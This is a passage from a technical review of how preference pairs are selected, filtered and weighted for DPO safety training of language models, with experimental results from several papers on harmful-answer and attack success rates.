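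The pairs in the top right cell are probably the most valuable for safety training, because their labels are reliable and the model can still learn from them. The phishing pair belongs there if the model has learned to comply. Selective DPO would drop it because of its high loss, while a method that keeps pairs with low implicit reward margins would select it along with doubtful and inverted pairs. Filtering first by a safety judge's score margin would remove many of those bad pairs. Pang and colleagues argue for keeping pairs with small score margins but training on them differently.

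### From chat quality to harmful answers

Most of these results measure the quality of general answers. The Selective DPO benchmarks test chat, and Djuhera and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code. Zhang and colleagues report win rates, and Qi and colleagues worked mainly with general preference data. A method that improves these scores could leave the rate of harmful answers unchanged or raise it.

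Zhu and colleagues tested RAPPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its helpfulness score was 0.693, 34.8% higher than standard DPO's, and its harmlessness score was 0.357, 21.0% lower. These figures imply DPO scores of about 0.51 and 0.45. The researchers present the results as gains, so a lower harmlessness score presumably means less harm. If a higher score is better, RAPPO made the model more helpful but less safe. Under either reading, the score is not a count of harmful answers.

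### A minimum gap and an acceptable winner

A large score margin doesn't make the chosen response safe, because a judge can also score two harmful responses far apart. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, therefore combine a minimum margin with an absolute limit. If S is a risk score, with lower values for safer responses, they keep a pair only if

$$|S(y^-) - S(y^+)| > \tau_{\text{margin}} \quad\text{and}\quad S(y^+) < \tau_{\text{winner}}$$

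For toxic language, they took S from Perspective API, a Google classifier that scores text from 0 to 1, and used thresholds of 0.3 for the margin and 0.5 for the chosen response. The invented pairs below show how the formula works.

| Chosen response's toxicity | Rejected response's toxicity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.75 | Kept |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | Dropped, because the gap is too small |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | Dropped, because the chosen response is too toxic |
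| 0.10 | 0.45 | Kept, although both responses are below 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | Kept, although the label is inverted |

The last row results from the absolute value in the formula, which ignores the direction of the gap. This probably mattered little in the experiments, because the chosen responses were the least toxic outputs of a detoxified model and the rejected ones came from the original model. A developer who applies the formula to a public dataset should use S(y⁻) − S(y⁺) without the absolute value. Raising the minimum gap to 0.5 would also ensure that every rejected response scores above 0.5, but it would drop more pairs.

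The researchers used the filtered pairs to train a "patch", a prefix of 50 learned vectors placed before the prompt, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. They first trained the patch to imitate the safer model, then trained it with DPO. Llama-2-7B produced at least one toxic response in 25 attempts on 99.2% of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and the patch reduced this to 12.5%. In another experiment with the same model and number of attempts, however, the toxicity patch reduced the rate only from 100% to 43%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

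For harmful requests, they replaced the numerical thresholds with a simpler rule, keeping a pair only if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. Because the classifier gives only two possible scores, the margin and the absolute limit reduce to this one condition, which is also the rule behind PiKacHHU. They first fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, which left them prone to answering dangerous requests, and then measured the attack success rate on 320 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviour.

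| Model | Without a patch | With an instruction to respond safely | With the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% |

The patch also reduced the success of three jailbreak methods from 100% to 0% on a sample of 100 harmful behaviours. This is direct evidence about harmful answers, but the filtering rule uses safety labels rather than score margins. DPO on the filtered pairs may have added little, because the imitation stage had already trained the patch on refusals from a model with a 0% attack success rate. Llama Guard 3 both selected the pairs and judged the HarmBench answers, so the same errors could affect both.

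The effect on helpfulness is unclear. With the toxicity patches, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, showed almost no change for the Llama models but fell from 49.4% to 44.0% for Aya-23-8B. For the refusal patches, the researchers report that perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another language model, rose from about 2.3 to about 9. They do not report how often these models refused harmless requests, and a model that refused everything could have achieved the same attack success rate.

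Arif and colleagues credit the filtering with substantially improving their patches, but they did not compare filtered with unfiltered pairs or try other thresholds. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 cut their toxicity score from about 0.24 to 0.12. Since that one setting can halve toxicity, the good final results do not show how much the filter contributed.

### The LLM-jp-4 rule

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, applied a similar rule to a family of Japanese language models. For each safety prompt, they sampled four responses from the model and had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, score them from 1 to 5. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and kept the pair only if the highest score was above 3 and the gap was at least 1. For ordinary prompts, they used a ten-point helpfulness scale and required a highest score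 above 6 and a gap of at least 2.

Sampling four responses instead of two makes a useful contrast more likely. If the model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, the chance of getting both a refusal and a non-refusal rises from 9.5% to 18.5%.

However, safety scores of 1 and 2 mean that a response violates safety, while scores of 3, 4 and 5 all mean that it is safe and differ mainly in usefulness or other qualities. The rule therefore guarantees that the chosen response is safe, but the rejected response can be safe too.

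| Chosen score | Rejected score of 1 or 2 | Rejected score of 3 | Rejected score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safe over unsafe | Two safe responses | Dropped |
| 5 | Safe over unsafe | Two safe responses | Two safe responses |

A pair with a gap of exactly 1 always contains two safe responses. Many such pairs could occur by chance alone. If the judge gave each of four equally good responses a 4 or a 5 at random, 87.5% of such sets of four would have a gap of 1 and pass the filter with an arbitrary label.

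The rule could also discourage refusals. A score of 3 means "safe but not useful", which may describe a blunt refusal. Such a response can never be chosen, but it can be rejected in favour of a more useful safe answer, and DPO would then lower its probability. If the four samples are three harmful answers and one blunt refusal with a score of 3, the filter drops the prompt and loses a clear contrast between safe and unsafe answers. Requiring a chosen score of at least 3 and a rejected score of at most 2 would solve both problems, but it would also allow unhelpful refusals as chosen responses.

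Liu and colleagues also removed any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to avoid teaching the model to prefer a particular length. In safety data, this filter can remove the most informative comparisons. For example, it would remove a pair with a 60-token refusal and a 400-token set of instructions but keep a pair of refusals of similar length.

After filtering, the safety source supplied 1,193 of the 154,561 DPO pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1,327 of the 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter model, less than 1% of each set. On 336 Japanese questions from the AnswerCarefully safety benchmark, the finished models averaged 3.69 and 3.70 out of 5 at medium reasoning effort. gpt-oss-20b scored 3.55, and GPT-5.4, which was also the judge, scored 4.43. These average ratings don't measure how often the models gave harmful answers. It is also unclear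 from these scores whether the filter made the models safer, because Liu and colleagues report no comparison with unfiltered pairs or other thresholds, and the models had already trained on AnswerCarefully data before DPO.

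## Keeping difficult pairs and training on them differently

Filtering out a preference pair also discards anything in it worth learning. For example, if a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, a filter might drop a pair of similar refusals even though the better one explains that a locksmith can help the owner. Some researchers therefore attribute the problem to the loss function rather than the pairs, so they keep difficult pairs but train on them differently.

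### MixDPO

Pang and colleagues make this argument with a method called MixDPO. They measure difficulty by the score margin, using the ratings that come with the dataset. On UltraFeedback, the method has three steps:

1. Sort the pairs by score margin, from largest to smallest.
2. Run DPO in that order on the pairs with a margin of at least 0.5.
3. Run supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the other 7,387 pairs, and ignore the rejected ones.

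In the last step, MixDPO uses the loss −(1/T) log π(y⁺|x), where T is the number of tokens in the chosen response. Like the SFT term, this loss directly raises the chosen response's probability, and it has no term for the rejected response that could offset the increase. But without the rejected response, the model learns nothing about which of the two was better.

Pang and colleagues tested how difficulty affects ordinary DPO by dividing UltraFeedback into three groups by score margin and training Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The large-margin pairs gave the best win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The small-margin pairs, which are the difficult ones, gave the worst win rates, along with smaller implicit reward margins and a slower fall in the loss. These results support treating small-margin pairs differently under DPO, but they don't show that the pairs are worth keeping.

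The table shows how several treatments of Llama-3-8B score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training on UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| Standard DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
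| CHES filter, 50% selected | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| CHES filter, 90% selected | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning below a margin of 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning below a margin of 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning below a margin of 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

MixDPO did best with its default threshold, but it did not beat standard DPO on every test. On Arena-Hard, the same model won 16.6% of comparisons with MixDPO and 20.4% with standard DPO. With Mistral-7B, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by less, from 5.1% under standard DPO to 7.7%.

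The comparison most relevant to filtering starts from the same DPO stage and then either fine-tunes on the difficult pairs or drops them. Fine-tuning raised the length-controlled win rate noticeably and lowered the raw win rate only slightly. Pang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning counteracts DPO's tendency to make answers too long, so the gain may come partly from shorter answers rather than from information that only the difficult pairs contain.

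Other results also suggest that the benefit is narrow. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all the chosen responses and skipped DPO, its length-controlled win rate was 0.3%, lower than before training. When they instead swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so that the hardest pairs got DPO, the rate was 8.7%, slightly below standard DPO. They present this as evidence that MixDPO is robust to rating errors, since the result was close to those of other methods, but it also means that errors of this size could remove most of MixDPO's advantage.

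### The comparison with CHES filtering

Both CHES filters in the table did worse than standard DPO on the full dataset. The percentages most likely refer to the share of pairs kept, in which case the stricter filter did worse than the looser one. Computing the scores for 60,000 pairs also took 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes needed to train on the full dataset.

These results count against using CHES to improve general chat, where a fall in the chosen response's probability may do no harm. They provide little evidence about refusal training, because Pang and colleagues kept far more than the 5% to 15% of pairs that worked in Razin and colleagues' experiment, and did not measure refusals or harmful answers. Pang and colleagues also don't say whether they used the length-normalised score.

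MixDPO's difficult pairs are those with small rating gaps, and in UltraFeedback, pairs with smaller gaps tended to have responses that were less similar according to a separate embedding model. Pang and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect the embedding model is at fault, but two very different responses can be equally good. The success of fine-tuning on these pairs is therefore weak evidence about near-identical refusals.

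### Staged-Competence

Kumar and colleagues keep the DPO loss for every pair and change when the model trains on it. Their method, Staged-Competence, begins by sampling an answer ŷ from the starting model. A small sentence encoder then converts this answer and the pair's two responses into vectors, written e below, and the method computes

$$a = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-})$$

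A high score means the model already answers more like the chosen response, so the pair is easy. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.2 to the chosen refusal and 0.7 to the rejected harmful instructions, the pair scores −0.5 and counts as difficult. If it is labeled correctly, safety training needs this kind of pair most. Its two responses can differ greatly in quality and wording.

Training then proceeds from easy to difficult:

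1. Divide the sorted pairs into three equal buckets, and train on one bucket per stage, starting with the easiest.
2. Within each stage, begin with the easiest 1% of the bucket and gradually add harder pairs. After t of T steps, the eligible share is √((1 − c₀²)t/T + c₀²), with c₀ = 0.01. Half the bucket is eligible after a quarter of the stage.
3. At the end of each stage, use the trained model as the reference model for the next.

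Replacing the reference model with the updated model resets every implicit reward margin to zero, so every pair starts the next stage with a weight of one half. It also lets the model move further from its original behaviour, because DPO now measures drift from the updated model.

The growing pool reduces the influence of difficult pairs without removing them. If each batch is a uniform sample from the pool, a pair a fraction d of the way through its bucket gets about 2(1 − d) times the average number of draws. Over five passes, the easiest pair is drawn about ten times, the middle pair about five times, and a pair at the 90th percentile about once. The hardest pairs in each bucket may hardly appear, even though the hardest bucket gets as much training time as the others.

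### Effects on harmful answers

Kumar and colleagues compared the method with their standard DPO runs on PiKacHHU, using the same three models whose safety training had been removed. The table gives harmful response rates for both, and for three simpler methods that use parts of the procedure, averaged over the same three sets of prompts and three training runs.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
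|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential (fixed easy-to-hard order) | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO (three stages, new reference models, random order within stages) | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence (one stage, growing pool) | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

The average attack success rate across five methods fell from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9%. One attack forces the model to begin with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, and its success rate on Qwen3-8B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. The improvement was smaller for some combinations, and three of the attacks covered only 40 harmful behaviours.

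These gains came with a modest drop in MMLU scores, of 0.9 to 3.0 points compared with standard DPO. The models still wrongly refused almost none of the harmless questions in XSTest. Models that retained their original safety training had less room to improve, because their harmful response rates were at most 6.7% after standard DPO. The largest improvement among them, from 6.7% to 3.8%, came from a single run.

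The results show that the order and timing of clean pairs can matter a great deal, but they don't establish that the hardest pairs were useful. Sqrt-Competence uses a growing pool over the whole dataset, so it gives the hardest pairs very few draws. It outperformed both simpler methods that lack such a pool, but some of the benefit could come from training less on difficult pairs. Testing this would require equalising the draws per pair or removing the hardest pairs, and Kumar and colleagues report neither experiment.

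### Training with fewer pairs

Kumar and colleagues also ran Staged-Competence on 75% and 50% of the data. The results are again average harmful response rates over the three prompt sets, but each comes from a single training run.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Staged-Competence, 50% of pairs | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Staged-Competence, 75% of pairs | 10.3% | 16.1% |
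| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11.4% | 4.0% |

With 75% of the pairs, the method beat standard DPO on both models. With 50%, it still beat standard DPO on Llama, but Qwen gave more harmful answers than it did with standard DPO. The researchers sampled pairs at random within each bucket, which kept the mix of easy and difficult pairs the same, so the experiment measures the effect of using less data, not of removing difficult pairs.

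Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 45,175 pairs built from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Qwen3-8B had a harmful response rate of 24.4% after Staged-Competence training on half the pairs, compared with 58.5% after standard DPO on all of them. With the full dataset, Llama-3-8B had a rate of 65.6% after Staged-Competence and 72.2% after standard DPO. Both Llama rates are far higher than those after training on PiKacHHU, which has only about a fifth as many training pairs, so a better training order did not make up for the weaker data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the BeaverTails pairs remain noisier even after filtering. A lack of variety could also have contributed, since the data had about ten pairs per prompt.

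### ComPO and Balanced DPO

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* proposes ComPO for pairs whose responses have log-probabilities within 3 of each other under the reference model. The paper calls these pairs noisy but does not assume that their labels are wrong. A developer first runs DPO on the other pairs, then uses ComPO on the noisy ones. ComPO makes about 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A change that lowers both probabilities fails this check, even if it widens the gap between them. ComPO then combines the results into one update.

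Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 32.6% after DPO on all pairs and 32.9% after DPO without the noisy ones. Adding ComPO on 100 noisy pairs raised it to 35.8%. But no run used ComPO on 100 ordinary pairs, so the gain could come from the extra training method rather than from information in the noisy pairs. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 14.4% on Arena-Hard after standard DPO but 10.5% with ComPO. The experiments did not measure safety.

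Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, look for a different problem, which is that a model may understand one response in a pair better than the other. They estimate this from how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token, a quantity they call mutual information, I. Their method, B-DPO, multiplies the chosen and rejected log-ratios in the DPO loss by the weights

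$$\lambda^+ = \frac{2(I^-)^{\alpha}}{(I^+)^{\alpha} + (I^-)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda^- = \frac{2(I^+)^{\alpha}}{(I^+)^{\alpha} + (I^-)^{\alpha}}$$

with α = 1.5. The better-understood response gets the smaller weight. A further factor keeps the overall strength of the update the same as in standard DPO.

To test whether imbalance matters, the researchers split 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs into a more balanced and a less balanced half and ran standard DPO on each. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the more balanced half gave safety scores 1.28 points higher on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points higher on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The less balanced half produced larger implicit reward margins, so those margins were again a poor guide to safety. Zhao and colleagues still reject filtering because it could lose critical information, but they report no comparison of B-DPO with standard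 DPO on the more balanced half.

Compared with standard DPO, B-DPO raised the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT from 84.0% to 92.0% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, from 70.3% to 73.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and from 78.9% to 85.6% for Vicuna-7B. For Qwen, the new weights alone gave only 85.3%, so most of the improvement depended on combining them with the scaling factor. The researchers did not report how often the models refused the harmless questions in XSTest.

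### What happens to faulty safety pairs

Pang and colleagues did not measure safety, and Kumar and colleagues trained on pairs that a judge had already cleaned, so neither study shows that wrong labels or near-identical refusals are worth keeping. Zhao and colleagues measured safety, but for dangerous prompts they too used only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

Staged-Competence could make inverted labels more harmful. A model without safety training tends to comply, so its own answer resembles the harmful response. If that response is marked as chosen, the pair gets a high score, enters an early stage and may be sampled many times. MixDPO would fine-tune the model directly on a harmful chosen response whenever the score margin was below 0.5. ComPO also uses the labels as given.

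The methods differ more on pairs of similar, correctly labeled refusals. Staged-Competence still applies DPO to them, so the probability of both refusals can fall. B-DPO could increase this risk. In the researchers' measurements, models tended to have higher mutual information with the safe response on dangerous prompts. If mutual information is twice as high for the chosen response as for the rejected one, B-DPO gives the chosen response a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one a weight of 1.48. The chosen response then loses probability once the overlap between the gradients exceeds 0.35‖g⁺‖², compared with ‖g⁺‖² in standard DPO.

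ComPO would probably skip many of these pairs, because it updates the model only when more than 20% of the random changes succeed, and the probabilities of near-identical refusals tend to rise and fall together. MixDPO is the most promising option here because it fine-tunes on the chosen refusal without pushing down the probability of the other one. A developer could try it after removing every pair with a harmful chosen response, but would also need to test the model on harmless prompts, because training directly on refusals can teach a model to refuse too often.

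## Choosing which safe and harmful responses to pair

A developer who builds preference pairs from scratch can avoid many faulty pairs instead of removing them later. For each unsafe prompt, the developer chooses who writes the safe response, who writes the harmful one and how to label them. Each writer can be the model in training, another model or a person. The label can be based on how safe the two responses are or only on their source, as when a response by GPT-4o always counts as better than one by a smaller model. Labelling by source takes less work because nobody has to assess the responses. However, the smaller model may already have refused a dangerous prompt, and its refusal would then be labelled as the worse response.

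### Seven ways to build the pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared these choices on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then trained it with DPO for three passes with β = 0.1. Every DPO run used the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and only the responses and labels differed between runs.

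| Method | Chosen response | Rejected response | What sets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | Model's own best | Model's own worst | Reward model |
| Full pool | Best from eleven models | Worst from eleven models | Reward model |
| Peer pool | Best from six models | Worst from six models | Reward model |
| Human labels | From the dataset | From the dataset | Human raters |
| GPT-4o over self | GPT-4o's | Model's own | Source |
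| Larger model over self | A larger model's | Model's own | Source |
| Human-chosen over self | Dataset's chosen response | Model's own | Source |

The peer pool contains the six models in the experiment, and the full pool adds GPT-4o and four larger open models. The researchers tested the results with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the attack success rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

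| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14% |
| Full pool | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Human labels | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
| Peer pool | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o over self | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 54% |
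| Larger model over self | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
| Human-chosen over self | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 57% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for every model, and the three methods that label by source gave the highest. The researchers found the same advantage with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. With only 100 test requests, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. For three of the models, the rate with self-generated pairs was 2 or 3 points lower than with the full pool, which could be chance. The difference between self-generated and source-labelled pairs is too large to be chance.

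The lead of self-generated pairs over the full pool also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a second attack success rate, based on searching answers for standard refusal phrases. By that measure, the full pool equalled or beat self-generated pairs for all six models. Keyword matching is crude, though. For Mistral-7B-v0.1 trained on the peer pool, the keyword rate was 89%, but GPT-4o judged only 3% of the answers fully harmful. GPT-4o's scores are also imperfect. It gave a 5 to an answer that listed what a hacking script should do but contained no code.

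The experiment has two larger gaps. The researchers do not report the attack success rate before DPO, so the source-labelled pairs may have made the models less safe or may only have improved their safety less than the other pairs did. It is also unknown whether the safety training made the models less useful. Models trained with each method scored about equally on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, but these were separate models trained on UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers did not measure how often the safety-trained models refused harmless requests.

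### Learning style instead of safety

To explain the results, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. With GPT-4o over self, it scored almost every chosen response close to 1 and almost every rejected one close to 0, but with self-generated pairs the scores overlapped. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps for GPT-4o over self but declined slowly for self-generated pairs. The researchers conclude that the models learned to recognise superficial features of GPT-4o's writing rather than what makes a response safe.

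DPO's weighting makes this plausible. If learning to favour GPT-4o's phrasing by itself raises the implicit reward margin m to 4 on every pair, the weight σ(−m) on each pair falls from 0.5 to 0.018, about one twenty-eighth of its starting value. The model then learns little more from the difference in safety.

Across the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often at moderate separability. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the classifier could hardly tell the two sides apart, the safety signal was too weak or the labels contradicted one another.

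Moderate separability is a poor target, however, because the classifier can also separate chosen from rejected responses by differences the developer wants. Refusals share stock phrases, so a dataset that always prefers refusals when instructions are harmful would be easy to separate even if one model wrote every response. The overlap among self-generated pairs may come partly from pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers, which a developer would rather avoid.

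The researchers also tested three simple differences between the chosen and rejected responses, using pairs that prefer human-chosen responses over self-generated ones. The attack success rate before any correction was 51%, which matches their result for Llama-2-7B.

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Match the average length of chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
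| Remove stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list symbols | 60% |
| Keep only pairs with equal relevance scores | 53% |

None of these changes brought the rate near the 10% that Llama-2-7B reached with self-generated pairs. Even the 9-point rise could be due to chance, because the rate was measured on 100 requests. Wang and colleagues infer that more complex, hidden features are responsible. Wrong labels would produce the same pattern, because none of the three changes corrects a label.

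### Safe responses on the rejected side

After fine-tuning on 50,000 safety examples, the models presumably refused some of the prompts. Labelling by source marks those refusals as rejected. With GPT-4o over self, the chosen response is often a refusal too, and DPO then makes the model's own refusal less likely. With human-chosen over self, the chosen response can be harmful, which inverts the label. Kumar and colleagues' judge called 82% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. If that share applies here and a model refuses half the prompts regardless of which response the raters chose, about 41% of its human-chosen over self pairs would prefer a harmful response to a refusal.

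The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparing human labels with human-chosen over self, because both methods use the same chosen responses. Replacing the dataset's rejected responses with the model's own raised the average attack success rate from 26% to 57%. In Kumar and colleagues' audit, about 98% of the dataset's rejected responses were unsafe, so few were refusals. But after the replacement, the chosen and rejected responses also came from different writers, so a difference in style could have contributed to the increase.

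Mixing responses from different models need not be very harmful. Training on the full pool, which includes GPT-4o's responses, gave an average attack success rate more than 30 points below that of any source-labelled method. A reward model picked both the chosen and rejected responses, which should have kept most refusals off the rejected side. This also weakened the link between style and label, since any model's response could end up on either side. The results don't show which of these two effects mattered more.

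Wang and colleagues describe variants of "GPT-4o over self" and "larger model over self" in which a reward model picks the best and worst responses, but they don't name the reward model or report results for these variants. A more direct test would keep "GPT-4o over self" and drop every pair in which the model's own response was safe. The rejected responses would then all be harmful, but the style difference would remain, so any disadvantage that persisted would be better evidence for the style explanation.

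### Why the rejected response can change what a model prefers

A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows how rejected refusals could make a model less safe. For a given prompt, let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses and π_l the distribution of rejected ones. If the dataset draws the two independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

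$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

DPO makes a response more likely if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The ratio of these two frequencies is raised to the power 1/β, so small differences in the ratio have large effects when β is small.

Suppose a model refuses a prompt 60% of the time and answers it harmfully 40% of the time. A developer uses all these responses as the rejected ones and pairs them with chosen refusals by GPT-4o. Text in the model's own style is then rare among the chosen responses. If refusals and harmful answers in that style are equally rare there, the formula multiplies the odds of a harmful answer over a refusal in that style by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which is about 58 at β = 0.1.

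A model that reached the minimum of the DPO loss would still be safe, because it would drop its old style and refuse as GPT-4o does. Training may stop short of that minimum, and the model could then keep its own style while refusing less often. If the developer puts only harmful answers on the rejected side, the same formula favours the model's own refusals over its harmful answers.

### Checked refusals from another model

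Refusals from an outside model can work well as chosen responses when every pair contrasts a safe response with a harmful one. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) built 43,961 English and Portuguese prompts designed to elicit hate speech about 16 minority groups. They then used DPO to train a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. In each pair, the chosen response was a successful refusal by Google's Gemini, and the rejected one was a harmful answer from the Llama model itself. Three judge models classified the responses by majority vote, which matched human labels on 90.5% of a sample of 2,112 responses.

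To test whether the training carried over to a new group, the researchers left all prompts about Native Americans out of the training data and tested the model on about 2,000 of them. The defence rate, the share of prompts that did not draw a harmful answer, rose from 32% to 73%. In another run, they left out attacks that present hate speech as an exercise in logic. The defence rate against those attacks rose from 6% to 39%.

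These pairs have the same combination of writers as GPT-4o over self, and a classifier could probably separate them just as easily. A consistent style difference therefore doesn't prevent DPO from making a model safer. The results suggest that checking the responses matters, but they don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who give no rate before DPO, so their source-labelled pairs could also have brought some improvement.

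Brito and colleagues tested no harmless prompts, so it is unknown how training affected wrongful refusals. The held-out prompts also came from the same generator as the training prompts, which may have made them easier to recognise. Because no model was trained on its own refusals, the experiment cannot show whether Gemini's refusals were better or worse.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares human-written refusals with the model's own, for a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. When human-written refusals were the chosen responses, the model refused too often and lost other abilities. The researchers attribute this to the refusals' wording, to which the model assigned low probability. They then used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to make the model write its own refusals. Training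 on these taught it to refuse unsafe requests without the side effects, but the researchers publish no rates for either version.

Their method is useful for a model that rarely refuses, since getting a refusal by chance could take many samples. In both versions, the rejected response was the model's ordinary answer. A developer who copies the method should check that this answer is harmful, or some pairs will contain two refusals.

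Self-generated refusals do not guarantee a change in behaviour either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes DPO on pairs of a good refusal and the model's own harmful answer. Accuracy on the training pairs reached almost 100% and the implicit reward margin reached 1.0, but the model's freely generated answers did not change, even on prompts from the training set. The report attributes this to a strong initial tendency to comply and a small dataset. At the run's β of 0.1, a margin of 1.0 means that the refusal's log-probability rose by only 10 relative to the harmful answer's. If the harmful answer had started 40 ahead, it would still be 30 ahead.

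Selecting pairs carefully can also reduce the number needed for DPO. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO on 5,406 filtered contrastive pairs worked better for Llama-3.1-8B than DPO on the larger original set. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, attacks that try to suppress refusals succeeded 28.8% of the time after training on 500 high-quality pairs and 33.3% after training on 500 pairs from the full data. With 1,000 high-quality pairs, the success rate was 24.0%, slightly below the 25.0% with 5,000 pairs from the full data. The comparison at 500 pairs suggests that the choice of pairs mattered, not just their number.

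### The quality of the chosen response and the size of the contrast

In general chat, improving the chosen response seems to help more than finding a worse rejected one. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback responses and used a reward model's scores to control the quality of the chosen and rejected responses. Better chosen responses raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between the chosen and rejected scores stayed about the same. Widening that gap with lower-scoring rejected responses, while keeping the chosen ones identical, added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

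The study also mixed self-generated rejected responses into the data. When these made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. A model's own mistakes thus appear to be useful as rejected responses when paired with a better chosen response.

The rejected response seems to matter more for safety than the chosen one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, changing only the rejected responses shifted the average attack success rate by 31 points. Pan and colleagues could use even high-quality chat responses as rejected responses with little loss, presumably because the model could still give other good answers. But on a dangerous prompt, a model that becomes less likely to refuse may comply instead.

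In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for the best contrast between paired responses when one model writes both. They sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and kept seven: those with the lowest and highest scores, and those closest to the mean (μ) and to one and two standard deviations (σ) on either side of it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

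| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 2σ | μ + σ | 34.6% |
| Highest score | Lowest score | About 45% |
| μ + 2σ | μ − 2σ | 48.2% |

Pairs of responses with very similar scores worked badly. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but weaker results than the best combination. The researchers suspect this is a sign of overfitting. For smaller budgets, they recommend using the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one.

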